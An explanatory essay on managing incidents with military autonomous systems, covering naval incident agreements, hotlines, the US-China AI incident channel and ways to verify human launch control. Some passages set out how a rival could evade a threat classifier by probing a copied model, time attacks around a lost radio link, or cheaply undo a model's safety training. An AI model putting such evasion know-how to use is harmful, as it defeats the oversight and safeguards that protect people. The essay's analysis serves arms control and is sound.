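If software classifies radar tracks before an officer sees them, someone has to enter the notice of a scheduled test into the software as well as telling the officer. Otherwise the classifier may score the test as an attack, and that score may reach a leader in a summary even though the leader's own foreign ministry has the notice on file.

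### Rules and reports at sea

In May 1967 an American destroyer, the USS *Walker*, collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. American and Soviet ships often followed one another closely, and their crews sometimes aimed guns or practised attacks. The two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972 to make such encounters safer.

Under the agreement, ships watching the other navy must keep far enough away to avoid a collision, and crews must not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. Ships use agreed signals to announce what they are about to do. Each side also gives notice, normally three to five days in advance, of activities on the high seas that would endanger ships or aircraft. After a collision or other incident, the navies exchange information through their naval attachés, the officers posted to each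 other's capitals. Delegations meet every year to go over what happened.

The rules make conduct easier to interpret because they remove some of the harmless behaviour that looks like an attack, though they do not stop an attack itself. Suppose that in a close encounter a hostile crew would aim its guns 80 per cent of the time and a crew that is not hostile would do so 20 per cent of the time, perhaps out of bravado. A hostile crew is then four times as likely to aim its guns as a crew that is not hostile. If the agreement cuts the 20 per cent to 5 per cent and leaves hostile crews unchanged, a hostile crew is 16 times as likely to do so.

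It also leaves most incidents to naval officers, who can complain about a reckless captain without turning his conduct into a test of national resolve. Neither side has to reveal how its ships work.

However, the text defines a warship as a vessel under a commissioned officer with a crew under naval discipline, and it defines aircraft as manned. A navy might be able to include an uncrewed boat as an auxiliary vessel, but an aerial drone falls outside the definition of aircraft. Software may also be unable to recognise or answer the agreed signals, such as flags or radio calls.

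### Hotlines

During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev could take many hours to send, decode and translate. Washington and Moscow set up a direct link in 1963. It carried text rather than voice, because leaders who write can choose their words and are less likely to be misheard by an interpreter.

President Johnson used the link to explain a military movement in June 1967. During the war between Israel and its neighbours, Israeli forces had attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, in what Israel said was a mistake. American aircraft were taking off from carriers in the Mediterranean, near Soviet ships. Johnson told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the aircraft were only going to investigate. The message arrived during the flights, and Soviet crews could watch where the aircraft went.

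A hotline is useful only if the other side answers. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, but Beijing declined. A government may refuse because it is angry, because answering would seem to accept the other side's conduct, or because it has nothing to say yet. If governments promised to acknowledge each message within minutes, even without replying to its content, the sender would at least know that it had arrived.

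### An agreement on autonomous incidents

Horowitz suggests an Autonomous Incidents Agreement modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. It would give governments a forum for sharing information about the deployment of military systems that use machine learning, so that an accident involving one of them would be less likely to cause escalation. He thinks it could build on existing talks between the United States and China about maritime incidents.

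Those talks continued in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026, when the two militaries assessed how well each side had followed their code of conduct for encounters at sea and in the air, according to 聯合新聞網's *與川習會同時 美中舉行海上軍事安全磋商* (2026), a report from Taiwan. Earlier that month, officials at a separate meeting in Washington on crisis communication discussed adding channels. Both groups could discuss autonomous systems without a new institution.

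The older agreements suggest what navies might report and when. The contents and deadlines below are an illustration:

| When | Who sends it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Three to five days before a deployment | Naval headquarters | Area and dates, the boats' markings, and how to reach their operators |
| Within 15 minutes of an incident | Duty officer at the control centre | Which boat, where it is, and whether it has stopped |
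| Within 24 hours | Naval headquarters | Whether the navy has found an order, and what precautions it has taken |
| Once a year | Delegations from both navies | Causes established since, repeated faults, and changes to the rules |

The first difficulty is deciding which boats the duty to report should cover. If it applied only to "autonomous" boats, every report would reveal how much control the software had, and each navy could avoid reporting by claiming an operator had been steering. Covering all uncrewed boats would be simpler, since the other side can usually see whether anybody is aboard.

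The parties also need to set the threshold for reporting carefully. A navy with 200 boats that each stray slightly off course once a week would send 200 messages a week if it reported every deviation, and the recipient would soon stop reading them. Reporting only physical contact would leave out near misses, which can be just as alarming. The parties could instead list events that the other side can observe, such as an approach within 500 metres of its ships, the activation of a targeting radar, or the loss of contact with a boat that is still moving.

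Part of the first report could be automatic. Under the international rules for preventing collisions, a vessel that cannot manoeuvre as required shows two red lights, one above the other, at night and two black balls by day. An uncrewed boat could switch on these lights and send a matching radio signal as soon as its operators lost control. This would warn the coastguard vessel's crew well before any message passed between capitals, although an attacker could use the same lights.

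Advance notice tells a rival where to look for the boats. A navy would probably agree to it for routine patrols near another state's ships but refuse it for secret operations, so other governments would have the least information about the deployments that worried them most.

### The US-China channel

The first formal US-China talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a mismatch between the technical experts Washington sent and the political and foreign-policy officials Beijing sent. Attendees told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side treated American concerns about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the discussion to export controls. Interest in talks revived in 2026 after Anthropic introduced its Mythos model, whose ability to break into computer systems alarmed both governments.

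On 25 September 2026, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the United States announced a dialogue with China and a channel for reporting incidents. China published its own account the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House said the governments had established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", would hold the next exchange "by November 2026" and would set up a channel for "SI incidents". China referred to an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents", and said the exchange would take place "in November 2026".

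Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the new term. The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports. If both governments use the terms for the same technology, the difference is mostly political. But it could matter if an official later took "super intelligence" literally and argued that the channel covered only the most advanced models, which would exclude a patrol boat's steering software.

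Bessent said on 10 November that the United States and China had agreed on a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents, and that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Neither statement defines an incident. A week later, public statements still did not establish who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

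Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mostly had civilian systems in mind. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, said an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

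Triolo pointed out that each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents, since it cannot pass on what it doesn't know. The months-long delay over Australia's Medicare portal is an example. The two governments would also need technical staff and an agreed threshold for notifying each other. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* similarly warns that without agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise action, the leaders' endorsement "produces a channel rather than a process".

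The choice of officials is awkward for military incidents. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the first exchange in September, and the governments have been preparing the next one through their trade talks, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. A military channel would be quicker for a navy than going through a finance ministry. If both channels were in use, officials would also have to keep the two accounts consistent, because a rival could mistake a careless discrepancy for a lie.

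The same report gives 27 November as the date of the next exchange. Bessent had earlier expected the Shenzhen summit to advance the dialogue, but the summit was to be a meeting between presidents, not the working exchange the two governments had promised. Public reports confirm the planned date but not that the exchange took place.

A channel including Russia is further away. Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that Xi proposed a crisis-communication mechanism among the three powers at their summit, but the leaders announced no agreement to create one.

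### The first hour after an unintended turn

Suppose that, after the collision in the strait, another uncrewed patrol boat turns sharply across the bow of a coastguard vessel at 10:00 and misses it by 30 metres. Nobody ordered the turn, and the navy that owns the boat wants to explain this before the other government responds.

Its control centre can quickly establish some facts. The boat's tracking data should include its position, speed and course, and the control log should record any instructions from the operators. The navy can find out which version of the software was running and which other boats use it. If the radio link still works, the navy can stop the boat and confirm that it has stopped.

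An hour is unlikely to be enough to find the cause. A faulty sensor might have given the wrong position for the coastguard vessel, or the traffic might have formed a pattern that was missing from the software's training. Someone might also have sent false navigation signals or broken into the control network. To tell which of these happened, engineers would probably need to recover the boat's stored data and rerun the software under the same conditions, which could take days or weeks.

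A careful first message would stay within those limits:

| Statement in the message | The sender's evidence after an hour | What the receiver can check |
|---|---|---|
| The boat turned at 10:00 at this position | Tracking data | Its own radar and video |
| The boat has stopped | Confirmation over the radio link | Radar, or the view from the coastguard vessel |
| We have found no order for the turn | The control log and the operators on duty | Almost nothing |
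| We do not yet know the cause | The engineers' first report | Nothing at first, though later messages should be consistent with it |
| Boats of this type will stay five miles from your ships until noon tomorrow | The order the navy has just issued | Radar, over the following day |

The third statement is weaker than "nobody ordered it", because the log would not include an instruction sent by another route. The fourth may embarrass the navy, but claiming "software failure" early would be risky. If engineers later found that a third party had interfered with the boat, the navy would have to withdraw its explanation, and the other government might conclude that the navy had lied.

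The navy would have good reasons to withhold other information. The software, the full sensor recording and the radio frequencies could help a rival disable the boats. Even an exact description of the fault could be dangerous while other boats still had it, since the rival could reproduce the conditions and make them swerve. The receiver would not need these details to decide what to do that afternoon.

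The message would have to arrive in time. Suppose the operators take 5 minutes to recognise the problem, the navy takes 10 to confirm the facts, the ministry 20 to approve the wording, the translators 10, and the receiving government 5 to pass the message on. The captain of the coastguard vessel would hear after 50 minutes. If the two navies had agreed on a bilingual form in advance and let a duty officer send it without the ministry's approval, the message would reach the captain in 20 minutes.

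The receiving government should send the message to the captain, nearby aircraft and the analysts briefing the prime minister, and have someone enter it into any software classifying the boat's movements. By early afternoon, the government could use its radars to confirm that the boat had stopped and that the others were keeping their distance, but not whether anyone had ordered the turn.

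## Making claims about AI use credible

The navy whose patrol boat swerved wants its rival to believe that nobody ordered the turn. On another day, it might want to prove that an officer, not software, decided to fire a missile. Both claims could be true, but a dishonest navy would make them too.

### Why software is hard to vouch for

Many arms control treaties limited things that inspectors could count or measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* gives the example of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, for which experts developed equipment that could distinguish types of missiles by the neutrons they gave off. No comparable instrument can show whether a boat's computer would fire without permission.

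Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, points out that satellites could detect a country building submarines or missile silos, while AI development happens indoors and mostly for civilian purposes. Even inspectors inside the building would have to see the code running to know what it was doing, and a determined government could easily disguise the code's purpose. Lin concludes that any agreement to limit military AI would be "fundamentally unverifiable".

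Software is also easy to copy and change. A navy can prove it has destroyed a missile by blowing it up in front of inspectors, but it may keep a copy of a program it deletes. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, warn that some weapons could already find, track and prioritise targets and need a person only for the final "go" signal. Making such a weapon fully autonomous could be as simple as flipping a software switch, so a navy's honest description of its boats could be out of date the next day.

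### Four kinds of costly promise

A government can try to make up for the missing evidence by making its promise costly. CSET's *Decoding Intentions* applies Quek's four mechanisms to AI. Quek classifies signals by when the sender pays and whether the cost depends on what it does later. The military examples here are illustrations:

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Does keeping the promise change the cost? | Example |
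|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, only a state that breaks its promise pays | A president publicly promises that a person will approve every missile launch |
| Sunk | Now | No | The navy builds a test range for its uncrewed boats |
| Instalment | Later, often repeatedly | No | The navy commits itself to paying for foreign inspections every year |
| Reducible | Now | Yes, a state that keeps its promise recovers some of the cost | The navy buys displays that help operators check the targeting software |

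An honest government loses nothing when its president makes the promise, but the promise deters a dishonest government from lying only if the lie is likely enough to be discovered. Suppose a dishonest government would gain 3 by being believed, and its leader would suffer an audience cost of 10 if the truth came out. With a 10 per cent chance of exposure, the expected audience cost is only 1, so the lie is worth telling. The chance of exposure would have to be above 30 per cent to deter it, which may be unrealistic for a hidden software setting.

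Voters may also forgive a leader who deceives a foreign rival. Yoder cites experiments in which audience costs were weaker for assurances than for threats, or did not appear at all. But in a 2026 paper on restraint, Patell and Guest cite researchers who concluded from a survey experiment that audience costs can make assurances credible.

Gubrud and Altmann expect powerful autonomous weapons to need extensive testing, so even a dishonest navy would willingly build the test range. The rival would learn from the range that the navy wants its boats to work, but not who will control them.

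The navy could also pay for inspections for years while keeping autonomous software elsewhere, then end the inspections when it was ready to use it. Quek notes that instalments can create their own commitment problem, because the sender may stop paying. Still, the rival would notice if the inspections stopped and might treat that as a warning.

Bluffing with the displays is more expensive. Suppose they cost 10 and later save the navy 8 by preventing accidents, but only if people continue to make the decisions. An honest navy would pay 2 overall, while one that switched to autonomous launches would pay the full 10. The dishonest navy would still buy the displays if deceiving its rival was worth more than 10. CSET gives investment in more interpretable AI models as an example of a reducible cost. In Quek's experiments, which were not about AI, reducible costs were the only ones that made a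 signal more credible even when they were low.

### Why honest states hesitate

A promise to keep people in control is a form of reassurance and, like most of the reassurance signals that Yoder describes, it can put even an honest state at a disadvantage. In *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann (2024) explains that a navy's remotely controlled weapon loses seconds to communication delays and perhaps minutes while a person thinks. An equally capable enemy might have time to destroy the weapon before it fires.

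The navy would suffer this disadvantage even if it had no hostile plans. It might also have another rival, and boats made slower to reassure one neighbour would be slower against both. An honest navy may therefore refuse to make the change.

A state might give up less by promising to automate only defensive weapons, but Yoder points out that such promises reassure a rival only if the rival can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. This could be difficult if the software that guides a ship's defence against missiles could also guide an attack on another ship.

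Patell and Guest (2026) consider a more extreme case in *Demonstrating Restraint*. They ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival if powerful AI gave it an overwhelming advantage. They don't claim that AI will make such an advantage possible, but a rival that feared this outcome might attack before the United States could obtain the advantage.

Today's signals may reveal little about how a much stronger America would behave. Patell and Guest describe two reasons. A sum that seems large now could be trivial to a country that AI had made far richer (the "power shift problem"), and leaders may change their aims or leave office (the "type shift problem").

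Their argument about sunk costs reverses the usual logic of costly signals. Suppose avoiding an attack is worth 10 to any state, and an aggressive state could gain another 20 by exploiting its rivals later. Being believed is worth 10 to a restrained state and 30 to an aggressive one. Both would accept a sunk cost of 8, only the aggressive state would accept 15, and neither would accept 35. No sunk cost could therefore single out the restrained state, and neither could instalment costs.

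A state could instead put down a deposit that it would lose if it broke its promise. If the deposit were 25, an aggressive state would lose more by exploiting its rivals than the 20 it would gain. This would give even an aggressive state a reason to keep its promise, though it would not reveal whether the state was aggressive. If AI raised the possible gain to 200, however, a deposit of 25 would not deter an aggressive state. Patell and Guest consider such escrow arrangements among the more promising signals, but speculative and largely unprecedented.

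They also discuss "foreclosure guarantees", which would make the feared action very difficult or impossible. One example is building AI systems that refuse to help with it. But nobody knows how to make models refuse reliably, and anyone with access to a model's weights can cheaply undo common forms of safety training. A rival would also have to be sure that no powerful systems existed in secret.

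Patell and Guest are more optimistic about rivals that are unsure whether AI can provide such an advantage or whether the United States would abuse it. These rivals may need only a little reassurance to decide against attacking, and several imperfect measures together might provide it.

The power shift problem should be less severe for the patrol boats, because secretly making them autonomous in one strait would bring limited gains, which an ordinary penalty might outweigh. The type shift problem could be worse, because a software update can change how a boat behaves without a change of leader.

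### Checking that a person must approve a launch

Suppose the navy arms its uncrewed boats with missiles and announces that none can launch one without a person's approval. A rival might accept this claim without proof. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) at Uppsala University analysed 128 arms control treaties from 1817 to 2021 and found that 40 per cent of the weapons they regulated had no oversight. Gubrud and Altmann note that states regularly respect the bans on blinding lasers and expanding bullets, which have no compliance measures. But a rival that fears a sudden attack is likely to want evidence.

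The navy could start by publishing its procedures. Doing so would establish the official rule and give other governments something to hold it to, but wouldn't show whether crews followed the rule. It could also reveal whose approval an enemy would need to block. Some countries already do this in general terms for nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a US law for fiscal year 2025 says that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. Russia, which had not joined the earlier joint pledges, told the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that human judgement plays "a decisive role" in its nuclear forces.

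Such texts leave much undefined. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) found little clarity about what governments mean by terms such as "human in the loop". Gubrud and Altmann ask whether an operator "selects" a target by moving a cursor over it, or by just saying "go" when the software offers only one target. More precise wording may be hard to negotiate, because Russia has objected to including terms such as "traceability" and "explainability" in international agreements.

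Foreign officers could watch an exercise in which a boat finds a target, waits, and fires only after an operator approves. This would show that the boat can work this way and that the crew knows the procedure. But the navy could switch the boat to another mode after the visitors left, and the exercise might reveal the navy's tactics and reaction times. The Vienna Document, an agreement among members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, already provides for observation of conventional military exercises. Altmann proposes similar visits to check compliance with a ban on autonomous weapons.

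The number of operators is better evidence against a claim of human control than for one. If 30 boats fired at 30 separate targets within five seconds and the navy had only six operators, people could not have chosen every target. Altmann suggests looking for this kind of mismatch in attacks by swarms. Having enough operators would show only that people could have been in control.

Nuclear forces already have detailed staffing rules. Lin describes the US Personnel Reliability Program, which continuously checks people with nuclear duties for problems such as drug misuse, debt or security violations. The government can publish these rules without naming anyone, but a list of operators would help a rival choose whom to bribe, blackmail or attack. Insiders might also be able to confirm or contradict the official description of the system. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025)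 lists whistleblower protection as one of four ways to verify what AI developers and operators do, but a navy is unlikely to let its officers discuss launch systems with foreigners.

Inspectors could also examine the boats. A full software inspection might find an autonomous launch mode, but it would expose the targeting system, and Altmann notes that the navy could upload a modified version soon afterwards. CSET's *AI Verification* proposes a narrower "verification zone" inspection, which would check only that no AI in the system can control certain functions, such as the use of force. On a crewed ship, inspectors might be able to trace the launch circuit to a switch that a person has to close. An uncrewed boat has to receive a person's approval by radio, so inspectors would also need to check the software that recognises it. Even this limited inspection could show a rival which signals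 to jam or forge.

### Sealed records

Gubrud and Altmann accept that nobody can realistically prove that a weapon has no autonomous mode, so they propose checking after an attack whether a person controlled it. The weapon and the operator's console would each keep a record. The console's record would include what the operator saw, the commands given, video of the operator's hands on the controls, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander.

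The navy would keep these files secret, but software would calculate a short code, called a hash, from each one. Changing any part of a file would change its hash, and nobody could reconstruct the file from the hash alone. A device with a public design, called a glass box, would store the hash with the time of the launch command. The console would also send its code to a second glass box on the weapon, to establish that the two were in contact.

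An international organisation would collect the codes during regular inspections. If it later doubted that a person had approved an attack, it could ask for the original file and recalculate the hash. A matching hash would show that nobody had altered the file since the navy sealed it, and the two boxes would show whether the command came before the launch. The organisation could also check launches at random. If the navy had faked 10 of 200 files, and inspectors could recognise a fake, examining 20 files would give them a 66 per cent chance of finding at least one.

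A matching hash does not prove that the video is genuine, since the navy could have staged it before sealing the file. Gubrud and Altmann acknowledge that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command. The file also could not show whether the operator thought about the decision or simply accepted the software's advice.

The hashes would give away nothing useful, but the original files could reveal what the sensors detected and how the operator responded. Altmann would delay releasing the files until they no longer mattered to the fighting, perhaps for months. Armed forces already record remotely controlled attacks, and hashing software is widely used, but the complete system is still only a proposal. Altmann says it needs development and testing, including a systematic study of how states might cheat.

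The system would provide better evidence that a person made a decision than that a machine malfunctioned. If a boat fired and its glass box contained no code from a console, the software could have malfunctioned, or an officer could have ordered the attack through a hidden channel so that the navy could blame the software.

A sealed record of a nuclear launch would come too late. This is one reason Altmann can be more hopeful than Lin. Altmann wants to check individual conventional attacks after they happen, while Lin is concerned with AI that might make a nuclear first strike possible, and a rival would need to know about such AI before any strike.

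### Proving which software ran

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes computer chips that would provide evidence by signing a digital certificate that a particular model produced a particular output from particular inputs. If the navy had registered its approved software in advance, a certificate could show that the boat was running that version when it fired. A limited version of this technology already exists.

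The certificate would apply only to the chip that signed it. It could not rule out a second computer connected to the launcher, or show that the approved software was safe. Tamper-proof chips that blocked forbidden software would help with the first problem, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that this use faces major technical challenges.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers adding such devices to military systems. If a device only reported on the software, a state could stop the reports and break its promise at any moment. The arrangement might still last if both sides wanted it and could respond in kind. A device that enforced the rule would give a stronger guarantee, but it remains an open question how the other state could check that the navy had installed it properly without learning too much about the rest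 of the boat.

Views differ on how soon technology will remove the conflict between proof and secrecy. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI governance credible without requiring states or companies to reveal their secrets. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative is also cautiously optimistic, but thinks it unlikely that tools from industry alone will protect secrets as well as states require in arms control.

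### What a rival could do with the information

If a rival knows that a boat can't fire without approval, it may try to jam the radio link before attacking. The navy might respond by allowing boats to defend themselves after ten minutes without contact. If the rival learned of that exception, it could jam the link for nine minutes, attack, and leave.

Revealing technical details can be more dangerous. If the software flags any vessel approaching faster than 20 knots as a threat, a rival that knows this can approach at 19. With a copy of the model, the rival could test thousands of approaches on its own computers and use only those that the model failed to flag as threats. Training data could also help the rival find situations that the developers overlooked.

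Rules about authority are usually safer to disclose than models or data. A navy can say that a commissioned officer must approve every launch without revealing how its software recognises a target. The rule can also stay the same when the software is updated. But disclosing too much detail about the rule can be dangerous. An enemy that knows only one person can approve a launch may try to kill or isolate that person. The Soviet Perimeter system was meant to deal with this danger. To reduce the risk, a government could say that authority passes to a successor without saying who or where the successor is.

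The timing of disclosure also matters. If the navy explains its rules before a crisis, its rival has time to ask questions, watch exercises and compare the rules with what the boats do, but also to look for weaknesses. Evidence released after an incident can be limited to one boat and a few minutes, and some of the secrets in it may no longer matter, but a rival will suspect that the navy selected favorable evidence or altered it.

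Sealed records could combine the advantages of both. The navy could publish the hash within a minute of an incident without revealing anything about its tactics, and release the file months later. The hash would not help analysts decide that evening whether the attack was deliberate, but it would prevent the navy from rewriting the file afterwards. If waiting was too dangerous, the navy could show the file privately to an intermediary that both governments trusted. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* similarly says that governments have to choose whether, how and through which channels to reveal their AI capabilities.

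Some states will still prefer secrecy. A War on the Rocks article about mutual monitoring of advanced AI argues that a state has little reason to take part if it expects a lead to bring a lasting advantage, because warning its rival would weaken that advantage. A navy that thought it had a decisive lead in autonomous boats might keep that lead secret for the same reason.

### Deliberate ambiguity

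A government could also decline to say how much control its software has. A rival that did not know whether a boat would wait for approval might keep further away. In the earlier Estonia example, believing there was a 6 per cent chance that Russia's launch system was automatic was enough to make Britain give way. Vagueness would also hide weaknesses, and the government would not have to correct its statement after every software update.

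Governments have used ambiguity to influence more than one audience. The United States has long avoided a firm commitment on whether it would defend Taiwan, partly to discourage China from invading without encouraging Taiwan to declare independence. A navy might similarly want an aggressive neighbour to fear a fast automatic response, and a nervous one to believe that an officer would have time to think.

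But a rival that fears an automatic response may decide to attack first. Suppose ambiguity reduces the chance of an opportunistic attack from 10 to 6 per cent but raises the chance of an attack out of fear from 2 to 7 per cent. The total risk rises from 12 to 13 per cent, even though ambiguity has deterred some opportunistic attacks. With a more confident rival, the chance of an attack out of fear might rise by only 2 points, and the total risk would fall to 10 per cent.

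Ambiguity can also encourage probing. The CSIS exercise suggested that players might probe a rival when they did not know how it used AI. For example, a rival that wants to know whether a person controls the boats may send a ship towards one of the boats to see how quickly it reacts.

The navy's vagueness would also hurt it after an accident. If it had refused for years to say whether its boats could fire by themselves, its rival would have little reason to believe a claim that one had fired on its own by mistake. Allies might hesitate to operate alongside boats whose rules they did not know.

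Lin's argument gives a government a reason to keep people in control even if its rival never believes it has done so. Even without a treaty or an inspector, the government can reduce the risk of its own mistakes by limiting AI to tasks where people have time to review the output and by keeping safeguards that do not depend on the AI.

A navy could be ambiguous about only some of its practices. It could say clearly that a person must approve each launch and let visitors watch exercises, while keeping its sensors and software secret. The hardest decision would be how much to say about boats that have lost contact. A rival would need to know whether such a boat might fire to protect itself, but could use the same information to plan an attack.
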